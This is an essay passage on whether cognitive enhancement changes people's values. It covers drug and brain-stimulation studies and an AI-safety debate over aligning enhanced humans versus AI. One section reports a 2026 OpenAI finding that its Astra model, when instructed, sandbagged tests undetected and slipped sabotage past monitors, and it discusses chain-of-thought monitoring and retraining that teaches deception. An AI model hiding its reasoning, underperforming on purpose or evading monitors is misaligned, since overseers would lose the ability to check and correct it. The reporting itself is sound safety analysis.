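Enhancement drugs affect what people want to do, at least for a few hours. *The Dark Side of "Smart Drugs"*, a 2025 review, describes work by Volkow and colleagues in which methylphenidate made students rate dull mathematical exercises as more interesting. The drug raises the level of dopamine, a chemical brain cells use to signal to one another. Another 2025 review, *Focus on Cognitive Enhancement*, links dopamine to attention, motivation and decision-making, and warns that too much of it can make people impulsive and paranoid. People who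 adjust their dopamine to concentrate better are therefore also adjusting a system that helps determine what they find worth doing.

### The price of a stranger's pain

Crockett, Siegel and colleagues (2015), in *Dissociable Effects of Serotonin and Dopamine on the Valuation of Harm*, measured a change in something closer to a moral value. They gave 89 healthy volunteers either a placebo or one dose of citalopram, an antidepressant that prolongs the action of serotonin, another brain signalling chemical. A separate group of 86 took either a placebo or levodopa, which the body turns into dopamine.

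Each volunteer then made 172 choices between less money with fewer electric shocks and more money with more shocks. The volunteer always kept the money, but in half the choices the volunteer would take the shocks and in the other half a stranger in another room would. The shocks were mildly painful, and the experimenters carried out one of the choices at the end.

Crockett and colleagues summed up each person's choices with a number κ between 0 and 1. Leaving out an adjustment for people's special dislike of losses, the option with Δm more money and Δs more shocks has the value

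(1 − κ)·Δm − κ·Δs.

A person with κ = 0 would accept any number of shocks for a penny. Someone is indifferent to one more shock at a price of κ / (1 − κ), which makes the value zero. If money is counted in pounds, a price of 44p means a κ of about 0.31 and a price of 73p means about 0.42.

Those were the average prices of a shock to the stranger on placebo and on citalopram. The price of a shock to oneself rose from 35p to 60p. Over the whole session, people on citalopram chose 35 fewer shocks for the stranger and 30 fewer for themselves. Because the drug raised both prices by a similar amount, Crockett and colleagues think it made people weigh harm in general more heavily, rather than making them specifically kinder.

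Levodopa had a different and weaker effect. People on the placebo would give up about 10p more to spare the stranger a shock than to spare themselves one. Levodopa removed this preference, and people taking it delivered about ten more shocks to the stranger. This result is less certain, because when Crockett and colleagues tested directly whether the two drugs differed in their effect on the preference, the difference could have been due to chance.

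The volunteers could not tell whether they had taken a drug or a placebo. Their pain thresholds had not changed, and differences in mood did not explain the results. Someone who now put a two-thirds higher price on a stranger's pain would therefore have had no sign of the change. Her friends would have noticed little either, because she would still want money and dislike hurting people, and only the amount of money she weighed against a given amount of pain would have changed.

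The same two drugs also affect how people learn. In *Differential, but not opponent, effects of l-DOPA and citalopram on action learning*, researchers gave them to healthy volunteers who were learning when to act and when to hold back. People usually find it harder to learn to act to avoid a punishment than to win a reward, and levodopa reduced that difference. So a drug that someone took to learn better could also change how she treats other people, though nobody has measured both effects in the same person.

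### Patients who began to gamble

Larger changes have appeared in people who take dopamine drugs for years. Parkinson's disease destroys cells that produce dopamine, and many patients take dopamine agonists, drugs that directly act on the brain's dopamine receptors. Some of these patients have started to gamble, shop, overeat or seek sex in ways they could not control.

In the DOMINION study, which Daniel Weintraub and colleagues published in 2010, clinicians interviewed 3,090 Parkinson's patients in the United States and Canada about these four compulsions. MDedge, a medical news outlet, reported the rates that Weintraub had presented earlier at a conference:

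| Compulsion | Taking an agonist | Not taking one |
|---|---|---|
| Pathological gambling | 3.5% | 1.6% |
| Sexual behaviour | 4.4% | 1.7% |
| Buying | 7.2% | 2.9% |
| Binge eating | 5.6% | 1.7% |
| Any of the four | 17% | 7% |

The published paper counted problem gambling along with the pathological kind, and put the two together at 5 percent of all patients.

Few of the patients in the right-hand column were untreated. According to NEJM Clinician's *More data on dopamine agonist–associated impulse control disorders*, 98 percent of all the patients were taking levodopa or an agonist, and a manufacturer supported the study. The patients' own doctors decided who received an agonist. Younger patients are more prone to these compulsions, so if doctors gave them agonists more often, age could explain part of the gap.

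Other evidence makes it likely that the drugs cause much of the gap. *Longitudinal analysis of the relation of dopamine agonist use with impulse control* (Corvol, Artaud and colleagues, 2017) found that almost half of patients had developed compulsions after five years. The risk rose with the daily dose and the length of treatment. It stayed high in patients who cut their dose, even by more than half, but those who stopped the agonist no longer had significantly more compulsions than people who had never taken one.

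The disease alone does not explain the compulsions either, because they also occur in people who take dopamine agonists for prolactinoma, a benign tumour of the pituitary gland. *Treatment of Prolactinoma* puts the rate among these patients at 8 to 25 percent. On a questionnaire about sexual behaviour, 8 percent of treated patients scored as hypersexual and none of the comparison group did.

*The range and nature of non-motor symptoms in drug-naive Parkinson's disease patients* reports that about 18 percent of Parkinson's patients who have not yet taken any drug for the disease also screen positive for at least one such behaviour. This seems to point the other way, but those patients filled in screening questionnaires, which pick up much milder behaviour than a diagnostic interview. In one of the groups, 18 of 103 patients screened positive, but none of the 18 met the criteria for a diagnosis,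 and healthy people scored about the same.

If the agonists account for the whole gap in the DOMINION table, then out of every 100 patients taking one, 17 would have a compulsion, and 7 of those would have had it anyway. If a patient on an agonist takes up gambling, his family would be right to blame the drug about 10 times out of 17. Before he started taking it, they would also have been right to expect that it probably wouldn't give him a compulsion.

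A person can develop a compulsion without changing their final values. A man who loses his savings at a casino while wishing he could stop still wants the same things as before, but has lost some control over his actions. His friends would be wrong about how he spends his weekends, but could still count on him to cooperate with treatment. Another man may come to think that gambling is the best part of his life and resent anyone who interferes. Only the second man's values have drifted, and the rates in these studies do not separate the two cases.

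Patients often hide the behaviour out of embarrassment, or do not connect it with a drug they take for a tremor. Doctors often overlook it because few screen for it routinely. *Impulse Control Disorders in the Polish Population of Patients with Parkinson's Disease* (Toś, Grażyńska and colleagues, 2023) includes these compulsions among the less well-known symptoms of the disease.

### Mr. B. and Johnny Cash

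Deep brain stimulation allows a more direct comparison, because doctors can switch it off. A surgeon places electrodes in the brain, and a battery under the skin of the chest sends pulses through them. Most patients have Parkinson's disease, but some have psychiatric illnesses that nothing else has relieved.

*A case of musical preference for Johnny Cash following deep brain stimulation* (Mantione, Figee and Denys, 2014) describes a Dutch patient, Mr. B., who had suffered from obsessive-compulsive disorder for 46 years. In 2006 surgeons implanted electrodes in his nucleus accumbens, a brain region involved in reward. Within about six months, his score on the standard scale for the disorder fell from 33 (extremely severe) to 8 (mild). He felt confident and calm, and called himself "Mr. B. II".

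Music had never mattered much to him. For decades he had listened to Dutch songs, the Beatles and, above all, the Rolling Stones. About half a year after the operation, he heard "Ring of Fire" on the radio and was deeply moved. From then on he played almost nothing but Johnny Cash, bought all of Cash's CDs and DVDs, and for years never tired of them. When the stimulator's batteries ran down, he ignored Cash and went back to his old favourites.

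Neither Mr. B. nor anyone who had known him for forty years would have predicted his taste in music correctly. His old taste returned each time the current stopped, so the change is hard to attribute to ageing or recovery. However, this is a single case, and nobody tested whether his taste changed when the device was switched on and off without his knowledge. Mantione and colleagues also suggest that Cash's heroic image suited Mr. B.'s new confidence, so the stimulation may have changed how he saw himself, and his taste in music may have changed as a result.

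### Which wishes count

*The foundational role of autonomy for brain-computer interfaces* (2026) discusses a 62-year-old Dutchman with Parkinson's disease. Brain stimulation kept him in a manic state that no medication controlled. His doctors judged him unable to give informed consent while the device was on. When it was off, he was competent but severely disabled. Leentjens and colleagues, who reported the case, asked him to decide while it was off, and he chose to have it turned on and live in a psychiatric hospital.

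Gandhi would have refused a pill that altered his mind in this way. The patient may have accepted mania because he would otherwise have lost his ability to move. If so, he chose under pressure, and his values need not have favoured mania. The philosopher Felicitas Kraemer suggested that he might have felt more like himself with the device on. According to the 2026 paper, this is speculation, because it depends on her interpretation of the case and not on anything the patient said.

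His doctors followed the wishes he had with the device off. That rule is sensible when stimulation causes mania, but it works less well when the illness itself shapes what a person wants. *The Ethics of Deep Brain Stimulation for the Treatment of Anorexia Nervosa* describes a hypothetical woman with anorexia who agrees to stimulation. While it is on, she welcomes the change in her desires and asks for more. When it stops, she is horrified and withdraws her consent. Following her wishes with the device off might mean acting on desires the anorexia caused. But her wish for more stimulation is also a poor guide, because stimulating a reward area can make a person want more stimulation whether or not she thinks it is good for her.

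Some philosophers would ask which choice fits her authentic values. *Clarifying the Normative Significance of 'Personality Changes' Following Deep Brain Stimulation* describes an account on which a decision is truly a person's own only if they understand the facts and the decision connects with what they really value. That is plausible as a definition, but it gives her doctors little help, since they are trying to find out which of two sets of values is really hers.

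The untreated self is not always the authentic one either. *Phenomenological Changes Associated with Deep Brain Stimulation for Obsessive Compulsive Disorder* argues that patients can behave more as they want to once stimulation reduces their obsessions, so a change in personality may be part of recovery.

Doctors could start with whatever a patient wants both when the device is on and when it is off. The woman with anorexia might want to see her children grow up in either state, and she could judge the treatment by that. If the two states share no relevant wishes, her doctors could go by what she wanted before she fell ill, if anyone remembers, or by instructions she left before the surgery. None of these approaches would settle every case, and a patient who has been ill since childhood may have no earlier wishes to consult.

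### How often stimulation changes people

Cases like these have made changes to personality and identity seem like a normal consequence of deep brain stimulation. Gilbert, Viana and Ineichen (2018), in *Deflating the "DBS causes personality changes" bubble*, searched more than 1,535 articles for evidence that they are. They found a growing number of theoretical papers about such changes but very few first-hand studies of patients, and many of the reports described a single case. They concluded that the ethical debate had gone far beyond what the evidence supported.

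Pugh, Pycroft and colleagues (2018), in *Evidence-Based Neuroethics, Deep Brain Stimulation and Personality*, replied that Gilbert and colleagues' findings weaken the claim that deep brain stimulation changes personality but do not refute it. Gilbert and colleagues had shown that researchers seldom looked for such changes, and a lack of studies is not evidence that the changes are rare. Pugh and colleagues still considered the changes a serious ethical concern and called for better ways to measure them.

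Researchers have begun to ask patients directly about these changes. *Becoming more oneself?* drew on the experiences of 18 people with obsessive-compulsive disorder. A change that affected one patient in 20 would have about a 40 percent chance (0.95^18) of not appearing in a group that small, so small interview studies can show what happens to some people but not how often. In *Parkinson's Disease and Deep Brain Stimulation Have an Impact on My Life*, a few patients and relatives described the patient becoming more impulsive, selfish, emotional or withdrawn. One man began to cry at films, which he had never done before. Some changes faded within months, while others lasted.

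These accounts are hard to interpret because Parkinson's disease itself damages regions involved in emotion, motivation and judgement. According to *Pragmatism and the Importance of Interdisciplinary Teams in Investigating Personality Changes*, both the disease and the drugs used to treat it can alter mood and personality. Surgery usually allows doctors to reduce those drugs, so a patient may become less impulsive after the operation because of the lower dose. Researchers also have no agreed measure of personality and, according to *Deep Brain Stimulation* (2025), a review of the psychology and ethics of the treatment, no single accepted definition of it. A personality questionnaire would also have missed details such as Mr. B.'s record collection.

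### From patients to enhanced people

These cases show that an intervention in the brain can change what people want without making them much more intelligent. They therefore cannot show whether higher intelligence itself changes what a person wants. How far they apply to an enhanced person depends on how her treatment works. A treatment that raised dopamine would give the most reason to suspect a change in her wants. Adding brain tissue or editing genes might not affect dopamine, but it could still upset the balance between parts of the brain that evolved together.

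Experience in the clinics suggests that her friends should ask about specific behaviour, such as spending and gambling, because she and her doctor might not mention it. They should also write down what she is like before treatment, and later compare her with similar people who weren't treated, because some of them will take up gambling too.

If an implant that could be switched off had made a woman far more intelligent, her friends could do what the Dutch doctors did and ask her in both states. Mr. B. could understand what it meant to prefer Johnny Cash even while he was listening to the Rolling Stones. But with her implant off, the woman might be unable to follow her own reasons for what she had wanted an hour earlier, and she would then be in much the same position as her friends when judging those wishes.

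## The dispute over groups of enhanced people

If an enhanced woman's friends could no longer judge what she wanted, other enhanced people might be able to. They could follow her reasons, argue with her and notice when she contradicted herself. Her friends would then have to trust the group instead of her. Writers on AI safety have argued about such groups in the most detail, because some of them want to create one.

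### Researchers one step beyond Einstein

Yudkowsky and Soares propose enhancing researchers to solve the alignment problem, the problem of giving a powerful AI aims that are good for people, in the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They think today's researchers are far from a solution and might not be able to tell a real one from a false one, and they compare them to alchemists. Knowing how to turn lead into gold should feel different from merely believing that you know, but the alchemists never noticed the difference. Their mistakes harmed few other people, whereas one mistake with a superintelligence could kill everyone.

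People a step or two beyond Einstein might catch themselves rationalising, and might stop expecting clever ideas to work when they don't. Yudkowsky and Soares hope that such people would no longer be systematically overconfident, though they would still make plenty of mistakes. If the things they called 90 percent likely happened 90 percent of the time, their peers could use their forecasts without following the reasoning. But peers would need to know that the forecasts were honest, and a good record on questions that are settled quickly might not carry over to the question of whether a superintelligence is safe.

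Yudkowsky and Soares say that enhanced people would pose no major "human alignment" problem. The smartest humans have the same basic goodwill as everyone else, and enhanced people would have essentially the same brains and emotions. They would also not have to keep their minds intact while growing millions of times larger, as a self-improving AI might. Yudkowsky and Soares expect only the usual trouble with organisations, where someone hired to serve others may serve himself. They think people can manage this on three conditions:

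- The members are visibly altruistic and charitable before they start.
- Their intelligence rises only slowly.
- They work in a well-designed institution with well-designed incentives.

They accept that people could reasonably fear a power grab. They also say governments must first stop the race to build superintelligence, because a large number of enhanced researchers might need decades to finish the work.

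The surveys of gifted adults give limited support to the claim about goodwill, but nobody in them was more intelligent than Einstein. Yudkowsky's own warning about brain parts that evolved together also applies here. A commenter on *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* objected that keeping an agent's preferences the same while raising its intelligence is hard in people as well as in AI. Genetic selection may have less of this problem than surgery because it uses variants that healthy people already carry, although no healthy person has ever carried so many of them at once.

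The condition about altruism is also hard to combine with the gain in intelligence that Yudkowsky and Soares want. The optimistic limit for treating adults is 45 IQ points, which would take a researcher from 145 to 190, roughly the top of the human range. Going clearly beyond that probably means starting with embryos. A committee can find out how a forty-year-old scientist has treated her colleagues and what she gives to charity, but it can't learn anything like that about an embryo. It could wait for the children to grow up and then choose the kindest, but by then a selfish candidate would be clever enough to know what the committee wanted to see.

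### Why Millidge thinks AI would be easier to align

The AI researcher Beren Millidge argued in a 2025 essay that aligning enhanced people is a harder problem than aligning AI. He imagines laboratories making eggs and sperm in unlimited numbers, breeding and selecting among millions or billions of embryos, and growing the best ones in artificial wombs. At a very rough cost of $100,000 per child, the trillion dollars that companies might spend on AI data centres would pay for 10 million children a year. He expects the technology to take 15 to 30 years to develop, and the children to take another 20 to start contributing to science. Society would then depend on their decisions, so it would need to be sure what they wanted.

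He thinks humans are a bad starting point. They want power, pleasure and status for themselves, clever sociopaths already plan betrayals and coups, and wealth and power tend to corrupt decent people. Developers can also control an AI in several ways that nobody can control a person.

**Reading thoughts.** Many AI systems write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer, and developers can search it for signs of deception. Millidge adds that if an AI reasoned in numbers instead of words, developers could still decode much of its reasoning without the AI necessarily knowing. Brain scanners can recover a few words or images from a person's thoughts, but they cannot detect a plot, and the person always knows she is being scanned.

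This advantage has shrunk since he wrote. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that its model GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over its written reasoning and is less likely to include anything incriminating. When OpenAI instructed it to evade monitoring, Astra could underperform on tests undetected and sometimes got sabotage past the monitors. OpenAI found no messages hidden in ordinary text, and most of these results come from tests in which OpenAI told the model to cheat. OpenAI also considers Astra better aligned overall. In a simulation of more than 54,000 programming tasks, Astra's more serious misbehaviour drew about half as many warnings as Sol's.

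According to Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new, more efficient AI architecture alarms AI safety experts* (2026), Astra uses looped Transformers, a design that lets a model do more of its processing without writing anything down. Outside experts feared that other companies would copy the design and take it further, until nobody could read any of a model's reasoning steps. Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the forecasting group AI Futures Project, warned that others might do this even if OpenAI went no further. The experts did not claim that the design had necessarily made Astra's own reasoning harder to read.

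Millidge limited his claim about monitoring to "contemporary" AIs, so these reports don't refute him. OpenAI could measure the decline only because it can still read much of what its models write and can order them to misbehave in a test. Nobody can do that with a person. But if AI reasoning becomes unreadable, one of the main reasons for his comparison will no longer hold.

Developers can pause an AI, restore an earlier version of it, or train copies of it in different ways, but nobody can return a brain to an earlier state. Millidge asks what society would do if 10 percent of a batch of enhanced people turned out to be sociopaths with an IQ of 300, plotting to take over. He argues that executing them, imprisoning them for life or brainwashing them would each lead quickly to dystopia. He acknowledges that retraining an AI until it passes every test may only teach it to deceive its testers,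 so being able to restore an earlier version is less of an advantage than it sounds.

**Selecting beyond the data.** Geneticists learn which variants matter by studying people who already exist. Almost none of those people are at the extremes, so the data cannot show what selection would do far outside the human range. Such selection could change someone's character as well as her intelligence. Experiments to find out would be slow, because each child takes about twenty years to grow up.

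A company that managed to align one AI could make a million exact copies of it. People differ even when they have the same genes, so each enhanced person would have to be aligned separately. Millidge concludes that if all these forms of control are not enough to align AI, we have no hope of aligning enhanced people without them.

### Replies to Millidge

The forum essay *Positives of a future with human capability improvement over an AI future* answers that control matters less if the starting point is good. Its main argument has three steps:

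1. An agent's values change smoothly as its make-up changes, without sudden jumps.
2. People who grow up in today's societies have fairly good values.
3. So somewhat modified people who grow up in somewhat modified societies will also have fairly good values.

Parents can't read their children's thoughts or restore them to how they were a year ago, yet most people grow up unwilling to kill or rob anybody. Societies also have thousands of years of practice at raising people, and voters can imagine a million Einsteins more accurately than a million AIs.

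Millidge does not think humans have any special access to human values. He argues that our morals are mostly cultural, that people pass them on through language, and that language models have learned them well from text. The models' answers do show that they have learned what people approve of. But a person can know this and still commit burglary, and it is harder to tell whether a model or a person will act on what they have learned.

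The argument for similar values works best for small changes. "Somewhat modified" could describe a gain of 30 IQ points, but it is hard to apply to an IQ of 300. The essay replies that enhancement would soon reach limits, because surgeons and geneticists can't enlarge the brain much and the human gene pool contains a finite number of variants that raise intelligence. *Overview* roughly estimates that those variants might still be enough to make people much more intelligent than anyone alive, and the essay does not dispute this.

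The essay argues that if enhanced people founded their own state and killed everyone else, this would be very bad but "it would still be a human future". That might matter to someone comparing humanity with AI, but it would not reassure peers who want to know whether enhanced people will leave them alive.

A commenter on the essay responded to Millidge's point about sociopaths. He thought it would be fine if 1 percent of enhanced people were psychopaths, because the other 99 percent could deal with them. He added that even the psychopaths would want someone to solve the alignment problem, since a hostile AI would kill them too. He expected the share to reach 10 percent only if the genetic data were badly flawed. For example, if many people had cheated on the intelligence tests used to find the variants, researchers would mistake some dishonesty genes for intelligence genes and select for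 both traits.

The same commenter suggested looking for evidence among people alive today. If high intelligence distorts values, he would expect more distortion in the drives that emerge at puberty than in those of early childhood. Researchers could check whether very intelligent teenagers develop stranger adult desires than other teenagers do. He did not know of anyone who had checked.

### They have different people in mind

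Much of this disagreement comes from what each side imagines.

| Source | Intelligence | How many | Who |
|---|---|---|---|
| If Anyone Builds It | One or two steps beyond Einstein | A research team | People chosen for their altruism |
| Millidge | IQs of perhaps 300 or more | Up to 10 million a year | Selected embryos |
| *HIA and X-risk part 2* | A gain of 30 to 50 IQ points | As many as want it | Anyone, probably as embryos |

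Yudkowsky and Soares could be right that a hundred kind researchers would stay kind if they were made slightly smarter than Einstein, and Millidge could also be right that no one should create a nation of people with unprecedented minds. A government could closely supervise a hundred enhanced people, but it could hardly do the same for 10 million new ones a year.

Millidge treats the figure of 300 with caution, and his argument does not depend entirely on it. He thinks millions of people as clever as the cleverest humans who have ever lived would change the world almost as much as advanced AI. But his point about selecting beyond the data is much weaker at that level, because such people have existed and some of them wrote autobiographies.

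The two sides still disagree about people just beyond the human range, whom nobody has observed. Yudkowsky and Soares expect such people to have ordinary motives because their brains would be built in the ordinary way. Millidge expects selection to have unforeseeable effects.

### An advocate's list of dangers

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who listed the dangers of amplification in *HIA and X-risk part 2*, works on amplification himself and expects it to reduce the risk from AI.

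One danger on his list is that societies have learned to deal only with the kinds of people they already have. Parents and teachers know roughly how to give an ordinary child a conscience, colleagues can often tell when ordinary people are lying, and the police can usually catch ordinary thieves. They would be worse at all of this with someone far outside their experience. An extremely intelligent girl might find flaws in the reasons adults give her for being honest, and conclude that a world run by such people needs major change. If other people persecuted her for being enhanced, she might become selfish or reckless.

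The countries and people that choose enhancement could add to this problem. If most countries discouraged it, those that went ahead might also be the ones that ignored other rules. Parents who were unusually sure of themselves might be keener to use it, and might press their children to serve the parents' own causes.

Benson-Tilsen's *HIA and X-risk part 1* offers the hopeful reply that very clever children turn against society partly because they grow up without equals. With plenty of others like them, they could learn to work with people instead of looking for something powerful to do alone. The lonely children Hollingworth studied make this plausible.

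But he also lists a close circle of equals as a danger. The first large group of enhanced people might form a community whose members all believed the same things and stopped noticing one another's mistakes. Outsiders might trust them too much because they were so clever. If they all decided that some kind of AI was safe to build, they might persuade everyone else to let them build it.

In part 1, he responds to the worry that wisdom might not rise with IQ by arguing that judgement and wisdom are difficult mental tasks, so more intelligence should help with them. This argument is reasonable for working out what a policy will do, but less convincing for patience or humility, which Benson-Tilsen lists among the traits that alignment research needs and that depend less on IQ.

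The philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu had raised a similar worry years earlier. In *The perils of failing to enhance*, Fenton (2010) summarises their argument that cognitive enhancement would speed up science, which would arm a "morally corrupt minority". Persson and Savulescu therefore wanted moral enhancement, meaning treatments that make people kinder or fairer, to come first. The philosopher John Harris objected that waiting would delay discoveries that save lives. Gordon and Ragonese, in *Cognitive and Moral Enhancement*, add that waiting could delay moral enhancement itself, which scientists have yet to invent.

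A commenter on *New cause area* proposed a compromise in which a charity would offer free cognitive enhancement to anyone who also accepted moral enhancement. He admitted that somebody would have to define moral improvement. The charity would also need a treatment that worked. The best candidates so far are drugs like citalopram, which led volunteers to put a higher monetary value on sparing a stranger pain, though the effect lasted only an afternoon. A ruthless person who could afford his own cognitive enhancement could refuse the offer.

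### The reversal test

Benson-Tilsen's shortest argument for enhancement takes three lines in part 1:

1. Making people less intelligent would not reduce the risk from AI.
2. It is not plausible that the present level of intelligence happens to be the safest one.
3. So making people more intelligent would probably reduce the risk.

Bostrom and Ord (2006) proposed the idea in *The Reversal Test* to expose people's bias toward keeping things as they are. Anyone who opposes both raising and lowering intelligence must believe that the present level is better than the levels on either side. The forum page *Reversal test* quotes their reason for doubting this. When a quantity can take many values and only a few of them are local optima, it would be surprising if the actual value were one of them. Bostrom and Ord therefore ask opponents to explain why the present level is a local optimum, and they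 accept that opponents can often do so.

Benson-Tilsen's first line is doubtful given his own assumption that advanced AI will kill everyone unless someone solves alignment first. People too dull to build such an AI would be safe from it, and a somewhat duller humanity might take longer to build one. He could reply that people starting with today's computers would probably build one anyway, with less understanding of the danger. That may be true, but it needs an argument, and he only says "no".

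He argues against the second line himself in part 2. Societies have adapted to their members' current intelligence, so a sudden change in either direction could weaken their laws and institutions. Similarly, if everyone in a town grew or shrank by a foot overnight, they would bang their heads or fail to reach the shelves, even though nobody thinks their old height was ideal. The present level of intelligence might therefore be the safest for now, which is a reason to change it slowly enough for societies to adapt.

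Several writers have disputed the test in general. Clarke's *The reversal test, status quo bias, and opposition to human cognitive enhancement* (2020) argues that Bostrom and Ord's description of the test needs changing. A thesis, *The Case Against Cognitive Enhancement*, takes up their challenge and argues against using genetic technology to raise intelligence. Bostrom and Ord assumed that the method was medically safe and affordable, so the test was never meant to show that a particular treatment is safe or that poor people could have it.

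The test is also a poor fit for small groups, because it is about the intelligence of a whole population. For a team like the one Yudkowsky and Soares propose, the equivalent question is whether the world would be safer if its hundred best alignment researchers were less able. Most people who fear AI would say no. That answer supports enhancing the researchers only if they could be trusted with the extra ability, which the test does not assess.

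### Letting everybody have it

Benson-Tilsen assumes in part 2 that enhancement would be open to all. He thinks restricting it would be wrong and probably impossible for long, especially if clinics use the same technology to prevent disease. He also considers this assumption a stricter test of his case, because he cannot promise that only good people would be enhanced. *The principle of genomic liberty*, an essay he recommends, goes further and asserts that parents have a right to choose their children's genomes freely, with several possible exceptions. A government that accepted this right could hardly limit enhancement to people who are visibly altruistic.

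In part 1 he argues that open access would also be safer. Most people do not want anyone to build a dangerous AI, and majorities usually restrain the few who break their rules. If only a few people were enhanced, they might escape that restraint, but enhancing everyone would make the majority better at restraining rule-breakers.

The majority would have to wait a long time for this. Suppose that enhancement works only on embryos, that people live to 80, that they count as adults from 20, and that every age group is the same size. Even if every baby were enhanced from now on, the enhanced share of adults after t years (for t between 20 and 80) would be

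(t − 20) / 60.

That gives 17 percent after 30 years and 50 percent after 50 years. If just one baby in ten were enhanced, the share after 30 years would be 1.7 percent. Nearly all the judges, police and members of parliament who had to restrain the first enhanced adults would be unenhanced. Benson-Tilsen notes in part 2 that people already alive would mostly gain little, which weakens the case he makes in part 1.

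Another commenter on *New cause area* pointed out that the technology's inventors will not decide how other people use it. If Bulgarians adopted it and Romanians banned it, he said, then judging by history, Bulgarians would come to regard Romanians as inferior and treat them accordingly. Benson-Tilsen replied that enhanced children would vary so much that no clear line would separate them from the rest.

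Whether he is right depends on the size of the gain. If IQ varies as much within both groups as it does now, and enhancement adds 10 points on average, a random enhanced child would outscore a random unenhanced one about 68 percent of the time, and few people could tell the groups apart in a classroom. With a gain of 40 points, that would rise to 97 percent, and everyone would notice. Ability would then form a smooth range only if many families chose gains in between, as a commenter on *Positives of a future with human capability improvement over an AI future* expects.

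That commenter estimated that a strong genetic enhancement could eventually cost between $5,000 and $25,000, about the price of an IVF cycle today. He wanted governments to pay for open research and to give parents vouchers that favoured no particular trait, so that officials could not decide what kinds of children people had. These measures could make enhancement affordable for most families in rich countries, but they would not help in a country that had banned it.

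### One hostile member in a hundred

Suppose that 1 percent of enhanced people are hostile, meaning that they would do great harm if they had the chance, and that 100 of them form a group. If one member's character tells you nothing about another's, the chance that at least one of them is hostile is

1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 63 percent.

How much this matters depends on how many hostile members it takes to do the harm.

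| Hostile members needed | Chance that the group has at least that many |
|---|---|
| 1 | 63% |
| 2 | 26% |
| 3 | 8% |
| 5 | 0.3% |
| 51 (a majority) | about 1 in 10^73 |

The group would be more likely than not to contain somebody who wanted to release a deadly virus, which would be dangerous if a single member could do it. If every dangerous experiment needed a majority vote, hostile members could almost never win one. Even requiring three people to approve each experiment would remove most of the danger, provided that the three could not act in secret and that hostile members could not persuade honest ones.

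Screening candidates would also help. If a committee rejected nine out of ten hostile candidates and none of the others, the chance of at least one hostile member would fall from 63 percent to about 10 percent. That chance matters little at Millidge's scale, where there would be many hostile people. If 1 percent of 10 million children a year were hostile, there would be 100,000 more hostile people each year, and safety would depend on whether the rest could stop them.

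All these figures hold only if the members' flaws are independent. Now suppose that all 100 members have had the same treatment, and that there is a 1 percent chance that it makes all of them hostile and a 99 percent chance that it makes none of them hostile. Each member is as likely to be hostile as before, but the chance that the group contains a hostile member drops from 63 percent to 1 percent. The chance of a hostile majority, which voting cannot protect against, rises from almost nothing to 1 percent.

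Honest mistakes are probably more common than hostility, and the same reasoning applies to them. If each member has a 20 percent chance of wrongly believing that some AI is safe to switch on, and they all form their opinions independently, the chance that a majority is wrong is about one in 200 billion. If they all read the same papers and trust the same brilliant friend, that chance could be as high as 20 percent. This is why Benson-Tilsen's close community worries him even if everybody in it means well.

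The variation that Millidge counts against enhanced people therefore also gives some protection against shared flaws. A company that can copy an AI a million times also copies any flaw it has failed to notice. In a thought experiment, the commenter who was relaxed about psychopaths said he would happily hand over the future to about ten clones of himself, each with a gain of two to four standard deviations. Each would have a different set of genetic edits, so that they could not all go wrong in the same way. The clones would still share most of his genes and perhaps his blind spots.

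### Choosing between safeguards

Slow enhancement is the protection most of these writers agree on. It gives institutions time to adapt and lets people see how the first enhanced group turns out before they create the next. Even Millidge counts the delay as an advantage, because peers would have 10 to 20 years' warning while the first children grew up. But enhancing embryos carefully takes decades. A commenter on *HIA and X-risk part 2* thought that one lightly modified generation would have to reach adulthood in good health before anyone attempted a gain of even 20 or 30 points. He guessed that this would take 50 years. Few governments would wait that long if a rival country or AI developers were moving faster.

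Mixing enhanced people with ordinary people would make shared errors less likely. An enhanced person who grows up in an ordinary family and works in an ordinary hospital hears opinions she would never hear in a colony of geniuses. The results from the Heidelberg students also suggest that her colleagues would gain from working with her, though she might lose patience with their mistakes. Such mixing would be harder to arrange for a team working on the world's hardest problem, because its members would spend most of their time talking to the few people who could help them.

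Outside reviewers could catch a bad plan if they had the power to refuse it and were willing to refuse anything irreversible that they did not understand. They would be most useful against a single hostile member whose colleagues were willing to explain what she was doing. They would be less useful against a united group, because a hundred people cleverer than the reviewers would all give them the same explanation. A second enhanced group could check the first more competently, if it had trained elsewhere and gained nothing by agreeing.

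Separate groups could also balance one another's power. Vinge feared a "sinister elite", and an elite split into rivals would find it harder to rule everyone else. *Positives of a future with human capability improvement over an AI future* argues that this split would happen naturally, since enhanced children would belong to many families and nations and no company would own them. But more groups mean more chances for one to go wrong. If each of ten groups independently had a 10 percent chance of turning dangerous, the chance that at least one did would be about 65 percent (1 − 0.9^10). Ten groups are safer than one if the other nine can stop the one that turns dangerous, but less safe if any of them could cause a catastrophe before the others noticed. Carlsmith's reservation applies too, because evenly matched rivals might still agree that their peers did not matter.

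Peers would be in a stronger position if enhanced people shared their needs. According to the essay, both would need clean air, food and honest courts, and a law to stop swindlers from taking the property of an enhanced child's parents would protect the Amish just as well. The first enhanced people would have good reason to support such laws because their own parents would be unenhanced, but their grandchildren might not have such a reason.
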